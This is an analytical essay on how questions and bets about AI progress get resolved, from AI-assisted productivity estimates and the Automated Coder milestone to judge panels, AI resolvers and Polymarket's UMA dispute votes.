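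The estimate of 2.8 assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold increase. Assuming also that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa estimates that research output grew by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08.

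People also use AI to write software they would never have bothered to write by hand. One example at METR was a tool that diagrams all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Some researchers may code with AI too much because they enjoy it.

Allowing for these doubts, Kwa puts his central estimate at about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and he has no access to the internal data that could settle the matter. But his calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI sped that work up by a factor of 1.3, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

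The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker indicator. Redwood Research guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code.

Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for converting researchers' output into the pace of AI progress. In the formula, the pace depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. With computing held constant, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes progress 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive.

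On these estimates, a question on whether AI has "doubled productivity" at Anthropic would resolve YES if productivity meant code (8x) or researchers' output (2.8x), and NO if it meant the pace of progress (1.77x). Of the three, the pace of progress is closest to what Anthropic's safety policy measures.

### Would a company rather lose its engineers or its AI?

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing the entire coding staff. Under the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

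The technical definition compares an imaginary company that has human coders and no AI with one that has AI and no human coders. The AI counts as an Automated Coder if the second company gets as much coding done as the first while using at most 5% of its computing power for the AI. The project's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", was far more demanding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required agents to outnumber the company's research engineers 30 to 1, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

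The comparison has an advantage over a list of tasks because nobody has to decide which parts of the job matter. AI can be bad at some things people do well, as long as it makes up for them elsewhere.

However, a company could pass the test without dismissing anyone. For example, its engineers alone might produce 100 units of code a month, its AI alone 110, and the two together 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, because the AI alone produces more, so it has an Automated Coder. But it would have good reason to keep both, and its headcount, job adverts and accounts would not show that it had reached the milestone.

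A resolver would have to work out what the company would do in a situation it never faces. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even imagining the outcome would not settle a dispute, because a company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would probably fall behind its competitors and fail. The reader thought the answer would be obvious only once AI was far past the threshold. The reader also said that losing the engineers could be anything from a manageable setback to a catastrophe, and that it was unclear where in this range the milestone lay. One of the project's forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses, said that all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse, and asked for a better idea.

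The two versions of the test can also produce different results. The technical definition covers only how much coding gets done, but a company choosing whom to lay off would also consider salaries, severance pay, lawsuits and everyone else's morale. High salaries could lead it to keep the AI before the AI matched the engineers' output, while the cost of mass layoffs could lead it to keep the engineers even after the AI had matched them.

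People's actual behaviour gives some evidence about one side of the choice. According to Kwa, programmers became so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a randomised experiment to measure how much it helped them. Their reluctance shows that they value the tools highly, but not that the tools could do the work without them. Evidence from an outage of a company's AI tools would have the same limitation. It might also exaggerate how much the company depends on AI, because engineers who had organised their work around the tools would be slower without them than they were before adopting them.

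Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its software engineers, since labour laws make layoffs a bad indicator. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI use of $600 a day comes to $150,000 over 250 working days, which may well be less than the researcher costs. The heaviest users' $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, which is probably more than they cost.

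A ratio of AI spending to payroll would be easy to check if a laboratory published both numbers and specified whether it valued the AI at customer prices or at cost. But the ratio wouldn't show which of the two the laboratory needs more, because companies often spend similar amounts on two things they cannot do without. An airline that spends as much on fuel as on pilots, for example, still needs both. To resolve a question on the Automated Coder itself, somebody would have to judge whether the company could better survive losing the AI or losing the staff.

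## Questions and bets settled by named judges

A question writer who expects people to argue over whether AI has replaced a laboratory's engineers can name a person or panel in the resolution criteria to settle it. The criteria also describe what these judges have to decide, and the question resolves to their decision. This lets people forecast things that no test score, announcement or payroll would show, but they also have to predict how the judges will decide.

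Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives an example of why a question might need a judge. Misha Yagudin, a fellow forecaster, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". A question writer can leave such a term vague, so that forecasters answer slightly different questions, or spend a lot of effort making it precise. Sempere likes neither option. With a judge, the term can stay somewhat vague because one person's reading applies to everyone.

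Forecasters may find it hard to guess how the judges will read a question, which *Types of specification problems in forecasting* counts as a drawback. Question writers can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand who will judge, what evidence the judges may see, how to combine their votes, who will replace a judge who drops out, and whether judges may bet on the outcome. Writers usually leave some of this open.

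Metaculus administrators judge its questions, except for the occasional one that goes to a Resolution Council. Under the site's guidelines for question writers, administrators normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Finding out how much of a single research paper was the work of an AI could easily take longer.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

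In 2019, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of the forecasting organisation Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who volunteered to judge questions for any forecasting project that asked. The organisers thought ordinary resolution criteria worked badly for several kinds of question.

One kind of question is about what would happen if somebody tried something. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted that by 2020 an AI could become superhuman at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The methods of 2020 could very plausibly have achieved this, but if nobody had tried to build the program, a strict resolver would have to declare the prediction wrong. The council could instead decide whether it was more than 95% confident that an attempt would have succeeded.

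The council could also decide what counted as "hard-coded domain knowledge", or compare results on two benchmarks if researchers had moved from one to the other while a question was open. Some questions would ask for an opinion, such as how plausible a particular expert would find a research programme in three years. The organisers warned that such experts had to be chosen carefully, so that forecasters would find it easier to predict the underlying event than the experts' views.

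To resolve a question about replacing machine learning researchers, a judge has to at least imagine a company trying to do so and decide what "replace" means.

Council members needed a technical background in AI, at least at the level of a PhD student, and had to understand how a question's literal wording can differ from its intent. They were to meet about once a quarter and decide by majority vote, and they could choose whether to give reasons. The organisers expected each member to spend five to nine hours on a batch of questions, including two hours agreeing on all the resolutions, and to receive a token payment.

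The council's request form required the exact wording of each question, which forecasters also had to know. Parallel Forecast could prepare a briefing for the council's members, which gave its staff some influence over the evidence members saw. The organisers planned to publish the verdicts as a guide to later cases. They could draw voters from a larger pool to replace a missing member. Their plan did not cover whether members could forecast on questions they would judge.

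The council does not seem to have lasted. Its first round was meant to run for about a year. By December 2023, Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, was again outlining a "resolution council" that could settle questions with no other resolution source. The outline was part of a long list of AI questions that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had commissioned.

Several questions on the list resolve to such a council's best estimate. They include when at least 15% of US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI, what share of GDP will go to salaries, and how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI between 2024 and 2040. The council is to make a good-faith guess at the spending figure, because China probably won't publish it.

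According to the list's entry on the risk of human extinction from larger training runs, using a council would partly defeat the purpose, since its members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. The same objection applies to research inside AI companies, because outside experts who have never seen how a laboratory works can only offer another forecast, even if they agree on what "replace" means.

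### A $1,000 bet on autonomous research

Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* accompanies a private bet of $1,000. The market's creator has taken NO, and Geby Jaff, who founded the company Archivara, has taken YES. Three judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. Jaff wins if they rule that AI agents produced at least ten of the papers largely on their own.

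To qualify, a paper must come from an agent given a single high-level research goal. The agent must have reviewed the literature, formed a hypothesis, designed and run the experiments, fixed the code, analysed the results and written them up. A person may approve, reject or slightly redirect the work. The key test is whether the person's whole contribution could be condensed into "fewer than 10 short natural-language instructions". A paper fails if someone kept steering the agent or redesigning its experiments, even if the agent did 80% of the typing.

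Unlike benchmarks of self-contained tasks, these terms cover a whole research project, and the judges can count sentences against the limit of ten. But "could be condensed" is a loose standard. A researcher might send an agent 60 messages, mostly corrections, whose useful content fits into nine sentences. The resulting paper would pass the key test but break the accompanying rule against dozens of rounds of back-and-forth.

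A bigger problem is that the criteria don't define "top". Papers only a few months old have too few citations to rank them by, so somebody will have to pick the 20, and that choice could decide the bet. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, normally meets in December but takes submissions in May. If the judges count papers from its proceedings as published in December, they will mostly be judging research done with the AI of early 2026.

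The judges also need evidence that papers do not normally contain, such as how many instructions the authors gave an agent. The judges could ask for the logs, but the authors don't have to share them. The authors' own accounts may be unreliable, because they may play down the AI's part to protect their credit for the work, or exaggerate it if they sell research agents.

Published papers also leave out most of what AI companies do to improve their own models. A company could have agents run all its experiments in 2026, publish none of them, and have no effect on how the question resolves. A YES would be good evidence that agents can carry out research at a high level, although a person could still have chosen every research question. A NO would be much weaker evidence that they can't.

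The market's title is misleading in two ways. It uses the word "mostly", but ten papers out of 20 is only half. It also gives a date of June 1, 2027, but nothing published after December 2026 counts. The extra five months are only for the judges to decide.

On March 24, 2026, the market stood at 11%, with about 2,300 units of play money traded. It listed one judge by name, a Manifold user called SemioticRivalry, and the other two as "TBD". Neither of those two appears to have been publicly named since. As of December 5, the bet is undecided because the papers that count toward it have only just started to appear.

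The two bettors would have done better to fill the judges' seats before December. Once the papers are out, each bettor can guess how a candidate would vote, and whoever expects to lose can reject candidates until the deadline passes. The criteria have no rule for an empty seat, and two judges could tie. The creator has promised to follow the judges' votes but also to trade in the market. The terms don't stop the judges from trading too.

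### How errors add up over 20 papers

Suppose that 8 of the 20 papers really qualify, so that the correct outcome is NO. The panel misses 10% of the papers that qualify and wrongly passes 15% of those that don't. On average, it will pass

8 × 0.90 + 12 × 0.15 = 7.2 + 1.8 = 9 papers

The average count is 9, one short of the threshold. If the panel's errors are independent from paper to paper, it will still count 10 or more and resolve the bet YES about 36% of the time.

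| Papers that qualify | Average number passed | Chance of a YES | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 10% | NO |
| 8 | 9.0 | 36% | NO |
| 10 | 10.5 | 76% | YES |
| 12 | 12.0 | 96% | YES |

The verdict is therefore reliable only if the true number is far from ten. Small changes in strictness also matter. If the panel wrongly passed 25% of the papers that don't qualify, the average number passed when 8 qualify would rise to 10.2, and a false YES would become more likely than not. In practice, errors will tend to go in the same direction, because a judge who reads "minimally redirect" generously will do so for every paper.

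The criteria also don't specify how to combine the judges' opinions. Suppose one judge passes papers 1 to 12, another passes only 1 to 6, and the third passes only 7 to 12. If they vote on each paper separately, each of the 12 papers gets two votes out of three, and the bet resolves YES. If each judge instead counts their own passes and votes on the bet as a whole, two of them count only six and vote NO, so the bet resolves NO.

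### What a panel of three adds

A panel is usually more accurate than one judge. If each of three judges has a probability p of being right about a paper, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. A panel of three judges who are each right 80% of the time is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Over 20 papers, it makes about two mistakes on average, compared with four for a single judge. If each judge is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single judge: at p = 0.4, it is right only 35% of the time.

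Judges who rely on the same information do not make mistakes independently. Suppose 15% of the papers contain a misleading account of how the research was done, and all three judges believe it. On the other 85%, each judge is right 94% of the time. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 80% (0.85 × 0.94), but the majority's is now only 84%. Adding more judges would barely help, because even a huge panel would be wrong about the 15%.

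This is the more realistic case for judges of AI research, who would read the same papers and company statements and might well follow the same commentators. A panel would gain more from one member who had seen the logs, or had worked with agents inside a laboratory, than from two more who had read the same blog post. It would also help if the judges voted before discussing the question, since a confident member can pass a mistake on to the others.

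### Judges who wrote the question

The Manifold user vluzko created two markets on AI doing machine learning engineering and is the only judge of both. One of them, *AI for AI 1*, is about AI doing this work at the level of an intern. The criteria list what such a model should be able to do, and say that it doesn't have to invent new algorithms, make code run faster or handle complicated training across many machines. The creator allowed a month, until July 20, 2024, for changing the criteria in response to feedback.

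Manifold's *AI for AI 2* (2024) asks whether a model can work at the level of a senior engineer. The model must be able to do the technical part of the job as it was in 2024, including writing code for large clusters and turning a paper into a tested program with no other input. It must also be deployed, because vluzko, who judges the question, did not want to decide whether a model that could only advise a person would have managed the work alone.

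*AI for AI 2* sets its standard above the engineers vluzko knows "at random ML start ups" but below the people vluzko knows at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Vluzko understands this standard, but it is of little use to traders, who don't know the people in either group. But traders can ask vluzko questions in the comments, which they could not do with a panel that nobody has appointed yet. A single judge is also more likely to be consistent across decisions.

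The price of *AI for AI 1* shows how much can depend on the judge. On May 9, 2026, the option for an intern-level AI arriving before January 1, 2026 was still open, at 75%. Nothing that happened in AI after the deadline could have changed the correct answer, so traders must have been unsure how vluzko would interpret the evidence from 2025, or whether vluzko would resolve the market at all. They gave 78% to the option for arrival before January 1, 2027, so they thought another year of progress would make little difference compared with the judge's opinion.

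On April 19, 2026, *AI for AI 2* still had an open option for an AI arriving before 2025. The option stood at 1%, and a trader had suggested resolving it NO. Such delays are a weakness of relying on one unpaid judge. Manifold's moderators can step in when a creator stops responding, but they would have to guess the ability of the engineers vluzko knows.

A single judge can also be an outside expert. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, name Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as the judge of two of their predictions. They give an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI will be able to write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing. An expert can judge the paper's quality by reading it, but needs evidence of how it was made to check the limits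 on guidance and computing.

Litt also judges a prediction that is much harder to settle. Ren and Khoja give a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 publicly available AI will do better research than most professional mathematicians in *every* area of mathematics. A single niche area where it can't is enough for a NO, and no mathematician knows every area. They give 65% to a prediction about "drop-in remote AI workers" by the end of 2027, which is the closest in their list to a prediction that AI will replace an AI researcher. It counts systems that a company uses only internally, but it has no judge.

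### Bets between people who disagree about AI

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries with little or no human help.

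The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice, with Marcus staking $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At these odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking on financial grounds alone. On January 6, 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. But both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the bet is over who chooses the charity.

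A panel that both bettors accept will decide the bet. It has "broad discretion", and may take months and consult anyone it likes. It has to decide whether a task is technically feasible, even if nobody has built a system for it. As a guide, the terms suggest that a task counts as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A lack of commercial interest therefore doesn't produce a NO, though it might have in the Othello example.

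The panel will need that discretion because three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so the judges must pass it on at least one of these three for him to win. Literary prize juries disagree about human books every year, and the Nobel committees often wait decades before recognising a discovery.

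The terms name no judges and include no procedure for choosing them if the two men cannot agree. They also don't cover what happens if a judge drops out. If each of three judges has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in any given year, there is a 37% chance of losing at least one within three years.

Neither man has the final decision, which is good because the count can depend on the judge. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". AI systems were by then writing large programs and putting mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form, so a less sceptical judge might have given a higher number. But Marcus can defend his count by citing the wording of the tasks. The programming task requires code to be "reliably" free of bugs, and a clarification of the mathematics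 task requires success on 20 papers out of 20.

The AI Futures Project also uses outside judges. When it published its *AI 2027* scenario, its *About Us* page invited people who disagreed with a forecast to propose a bet. The project had confirmed two bets by the time of its follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The judge is Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel. He knows a great deal about software, but to judge the milestone he would need to know how many agents a leading AI company could run and how fast they would work compared with its best engineer. Unless a company releases such a system or shows him its internal data, he will have to rely on the same public claims as everyone else.

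In the other bet, the researcher Jan Kulveit stands to win $100 if *AI 2027* turns out to be less accurate than an older scenario by one of its authors, and to lose $800 if it doesn't. The judges will be "some subset" of three people and the top three AIs as of April 2028. This lets the bettors replace a judge who drops out, but the six candidates can form 63 different panels, and the post doesn't explain who picks one. A bettor who could choose the panel after hearing the candidates' opinions might be able to decide the outcome.

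The project judges its own bounties. It offers at least $250 to anyone who changes its staff's minds about an important forecast so much that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. Only the staff can know whether that has happened, and they also have to pay, so the arrangement depends on their caring more about their reputation than about the money.

### Letting the bettors settle it

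Bettors can often settle a bet without a judge because one of them concedes. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adjudicates that bet only if the bettors cannot agree.

A concession is good evidence because the person making it has a reason not to. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve YES if *either* Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano had put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. An acknowledgement by Christiano would therefore have been convincing, but one from Yudkowsky, whose forecast it would support, was also enough to resolve the question.

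Traders on that market also disagreed about what the two men should accept. The AI had to exist before the contest, so one trader argued that a later model winning gold on the previous year's problems would not count. Another would have called on the two men to settle the bet anyway, "at least in spirit". Friends can settle a bet between themselves however they like, but here other people had bet on what they would decide.

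*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth (2026)* depends much less on anyone's opinion, because an official statistical series decides the outcome. Five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, have staked a total of $300,000 on whether, by the end of 2033, US economic output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. A special rule covers results between 14.5% and 15.5%. The bettors will choose a neutral arbiter only if there is a dispute or the government stops publishing the series.

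The two sides of the growth bet may find it hard to agree on an arbiter, because by the time they need one, each side will know which candidates favour it. The risk is small because the arbiter will probably never have to decide anything, whereas the judges in the bet on autonomous research have to make 20 difficult decisions whatever happens. Neither bet uses escrow, so the winners will depend on the losers to pay.

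### AI systems as judges

AI agents can do some of this work more cheaply. Bosse and colleagues had three agents research and resolve each of their 1,499 questions. All three ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with different instructions. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 also voted on those. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions, taking an average of 13 minutes for each, and found four mistakes. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

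The questions made the system's accuracy of about 95% easier to achieve. The system resolved 71% of them as NO, so a program that always answered NO would have been right about 70% of the time. The questions had also passed a strict filter. None of their 12 topics, which included court cases, hurricanes and the Gaza war, was AI research.

The agents also made correlated errors, which limit what a panel can add. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on 100 or more. None of the three would have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from Opus, which voted only when the others were divided. Judging by the expert's sample, about 58 questions should have been annulled. More copies of Gemini would not have caught the others that should have been annulled, because they all tended to accept search results without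 checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

Proving that something did not happen was especially difficult. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they found no news of the additions and took this as evidence that there had been none. The agents also had trouble with search forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDF files. An agent that treats missing search results as a NO would be a poor judge of research that companies keep out of the news.

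More capable models make fewer errors when resolving questions. For example, one question depended on whether a government web page had listed certain grants during a particular period. Gemini accepted the page's "last updated" date, while Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer or looked up archived copies. AI models are improving quickly, so their error rates on ordinary questions have probably fallen since January 2026.

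Some prediction markets already have AI resolvers. On Manifold, an AI runs a market called "ai singularity props". Traders can suggest new options, ask what an option means or submit evidence that one should resolve, and the AI searches the web before it decides. It also rewrites options it finds ambiguous, which could change the value of existing bets. Because traders choose what evidence to submit and have bet on the answer, the market imposes a one-week block on anyone who acts in bad faith.

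An AI judge may have a conflict of interest when the question is about AI. If the top three models in April 2028 come from companies that appear thinly disguised in *AI 2027*, those companies will have had some control over how the models describe the companies' progress. The Kulveit bet also doesn't specify what instructions the AIs will receive. Whoever writes them could influence the verdict, since different instructions alone made copies of Gemini disagree more often.

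## How disputed resolutions have been decided

Losing traders sometimes object to a resolution even when a judge has been named. In January 2026 vluzko, the Manifold user who judges the two *AI for AI* markets, resolved an older question about AI programmers as NO, and a trader argued that the written criteria required YES.

### Whether AI could do an entry-level coder's job

Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* had been open for almost four years. To count, an AI had to take coding tasks described in ordinary language and do the full job of someone "just out of undergrad", which meant editing a copy of the code, writing tests, submitting the changes and going back and forth with managers. It could use extra tools, and several AI models could share the work.

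The criteria list the steps of the job but don't specify how well the AI has to do them. Traders noticed this early, and one pointed out that somebody could probably already build a program that did everything on the list badly. Vluzko answered in the comments that the AI had to be as good as an entry-level coder, and that the most straightforward route to a YES would be tech companies starting to use AI for entry-level work.

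In March 2025 vluzko commented that existing AIs could not already replace entry-level coders. An automatic summary of this comment was added to the market's description, but it defined existing AIs as models "available at the time of resolution". Read literally, this definition made a YES resolution impossible, since any AI that met the criteria would have to be available by then. The wording stayed in the description for ten months, but nobody seems to have relied on the literal reading.

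When resolving the market on January 6, vluzko explained that AI felt "incredibly close", but did not find it useful to hand Claude Code a junior developer's amount of work and then just review the result.

AdamK, a trader, objected that this was a different standard from the written one, and that vluzko should have specified it earlier. Real graduates vary a lot, and AdamK doubted that the best AI tools were worse than the median graduate. AdamK had also asked three AI systems, and all three answers favoured YES, one tentatively. Another trader, IsaacKing, had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a project that IsaacKing thought anyone worth hiring could do easily. AdamK replied that at most 80% of recent graduates would have managed it in 80 hours.

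None of this evidence is strong. The three AI systems each answered once, from a prompt AdamK wrote, and IsaacKing tested only one project. In a fairer test, AI and recent graduates would have done the same sample of junior developers' tasks, and reviewers would have judged the work without knowing who did it.

AdamK has a point about the wording, because the description contains no test of whether a manager would find the AI useful. But vluzko's early comment set the standard at an entry-level coder's ability, and giving the AI work and reviewing it is a reasonable way to check whether it meets that standard. The ruling is at least defensible, and Manifold's moderators require only that.

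Vluzko also argued that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification. Several had asked, but vluzko's short answers left much of the standard undefined. AdamK had seen no need to ask a resolver to apply the published criteria.

Vluzko's other defence was that the market price matched the decision. When the price strongly matches the resolver's view, vluzko wrote, there is no good reason to stop for discussion, because the price already represents the consensus. But the price was a forecast of what vluzko would decide. If every trader believed that AI had met the written criteria but gave vluzko only a 10% chance of resolving YES, the price would be 10%, and vluzko could cite it as agreement that AI had not met them.

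The low price shows that few traders would have been surprised by a NO, which matters for fairness. It may also reflect what traders knew from using coding tools, but it's impossible to tell from the price alone how much was that knowledge and how much was their guesses about vluzko. If resolvers routinely followed the price, a trader could also get the outcome they wanted by buying enough shares to move it. Trading in this market totaled only about 26,000 units of play money, including 2,500 from a single purchase of NO.

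A few days of discussion would have had little downside, and it would have let AdamK present the case for YES before the decision rather than after it.

### OpenAI's secret project

Ninety people answered the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* (Barnett, 2020), and their combined forecast was June 11, 2021. The question closed in March 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on May 10, 2022, so nobody received a score.

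Metaculus could not yet annul questions in 2022, so a resolution of "Ambiguous" might mean either that the facts were unclear or that the question's wording did not fit them. OpenAI released several systems in the period, including GPT-3, and a resolver would have had to know which of them, if any, had been the secret project. OpenAI could also have abandoned the project or merged it into other work, leaving nothing to unveil.

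### The Mathematical Olympiad market

The Manifold market on whether Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky would acknowledge an Olympiad gold for AI was much larger, with about 2,900 traders by July 12, 2025, when the price was 45%. Its text came from Christiano's February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and the market's creator amended that text during trading. One update limited the qualifying contests to those of 2023 to 2025, although the bet had also included 2022. In July 2024 the title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025".

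The new title was meant to clarify the market, but it left unclear what the deadline applied to. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had written of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". An AI finished in October that solved July's problems would fit Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's, and it might have seen the solutions in training. Christiano wrote that he would have given this broader version about 10%, compared with 8% for his own.

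One trader kept wanting to bet but decided against it, because the outcome depended on whether two people thought the test was fair (Manifold).

Shortly before the contest, Christiano explained how he would resolve the market. The AI had to work within the students' limit of 4.5 hours on each of the two days, and only fully correct answers counted. The company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible, and if the grading was seriously uncertain, he would resolve the market to his own probability that the answers deserved gold. He also conceded that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a later attempt, the market would probably resolve YES.

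The result didn't depend on an attempt late in the year. Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold (Epoch AI, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025). Yudkowsky commented that he and Christiano would work out how their bet had settled and write it up (Manifold). The market appears to have resolved YES.

Two other markets on the same contest had the opposite outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some people outside the laboratory could already run the model, and the winning models were not public. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* was to resolve YES if "any AI" won gold, but its named sources were two organisations that run their own AI mathematics challenges. A YES share cost a tenth of a cent around January 2026, months after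 the laboratories' results, so traders evidently expected those organisations to decide the outcome.

| Market | What a YES required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, two named people | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | Apparently YES |
| Manifold, public access | Outsiders can run the model before the contest | NO on July 29, 2025 |
| Polymarket | Gold, as shown by either of two challenge organisers | YES priced at 0.1 cents |

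Someone who had read only the titles could have been right about AI and lost money on Polymarket, where traders exchanged about $1 million.

### How Polymarket handles a challenge

Polymarket's procedure is meant to settle most markets without a vote. A proposed outcome stands unless somebody challenges it within two hours, and only a second challenge leads to a vote by holders of UMA tokens. According to Polymarket, people first debate the question on UMA's chat server for 24 to 48 hours. Token holders then vote for about 48 hours. They submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards, and those with more tokens get more votes.

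A proposer who was wrong or too early loses their bond. According to an older version of Polymarket's documentation, a proposer who wins the vote gets their bond back plus half of the challenger's bond. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to those on the winning side.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes in blockchain records, a dispute rate of about 1%. Still, trading in disputed Polymarket events totaled $972 million, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026).

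Polymarket can also publish "additional context" after trading has begun. Under its rules, these clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them. Of those he could match to a request for an outcome, 83% came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer, when people may already have held shares.

### Whether the vote costs less than the stakes

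Financial incentives are meant to protect the token vote. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote is supposed to cost more than anyone could gain from it. *Mantic Monday* adds that an attack gives bystanders a reason to buy tokens and vote for the truth, since they collect the attacker's forfeited tokens if their side wins. Token holders also lose money if people stop trusting the system.

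Critics reply that the tokens are now too cheap and too few people hold them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a resolution. In May 2026, Barron's (2026) put the value of all UMA tokens at about $46 million.

Suppose an attacker buys $15 million of these tokens, roughly a third, without driving up the price. If half of all tokens vote, the attacker has just over 65% of the vote. The attacker can sell the tokens afterwards. If the scandal cuts their price by 40%, the loss is $6 million, and the attack is profitable if the false outcome earns the attacker more than that in bets. Someone who already holds the tokens needs no new money. As *SoK* points out, the fall in price would also make the next attack cheaper.

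Few markets offer one trader that much. Reported trading volume overstates the amount at stake because it counts a share again each time it is traded. But an attacker could bet on several markets at once, and a large holder can influence a vote without a majority if other voters expect the holder's side to win.

Voters often have bets on the disputes they decide. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a direct stake in about one dispute in five. Barron's found such voters in 36 of the 50 votes it sampled, and they voted in line with their bets every time. They may still have voted honestly, because someone who believes the answer is NO will both bet on NO and vote for it. But they are not the impartial arbiters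 that Polymarket's website describes.

UMA told Barron's that economic incentives secure the process, while Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called it "messy". *Mantic Monday* describes the disputes as few for a site that resolves about a thousand markets a month. It classifies only one of the disputes it reviewed as a real breakdown of the vote.

That case was a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, attributes the outcome of the $7 million market to one participant with about 25% of the voting power. *Mantic Monday* gives more weight to timing. In its account, holders of YES pushed for a resolution when Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended NO with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch, and Polymarket then changed its recommendation to YES.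 The final vote was 99% for YES.

A 99% vote for an outcome is weak evidence that the outcome is correct, because voters lose tokens if they are in the minority. Once they can guess which side will win, they have a reason to vote for it whatever they believe.

### A sale in May and a filing in June

Polymarket had a question on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that somebody had proposed resolving the question as NO before people noticed the filing.

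Holders of YES argued that the question was about when Strategy sold bitcoin, and the filing showed that the sale came before the deadline. The other side argued that nobody could have confirmed the sale in time. Polymarket took the second view on June 1, writing in a note that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify". Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the market as NO, and the question went to a vote. NO won with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

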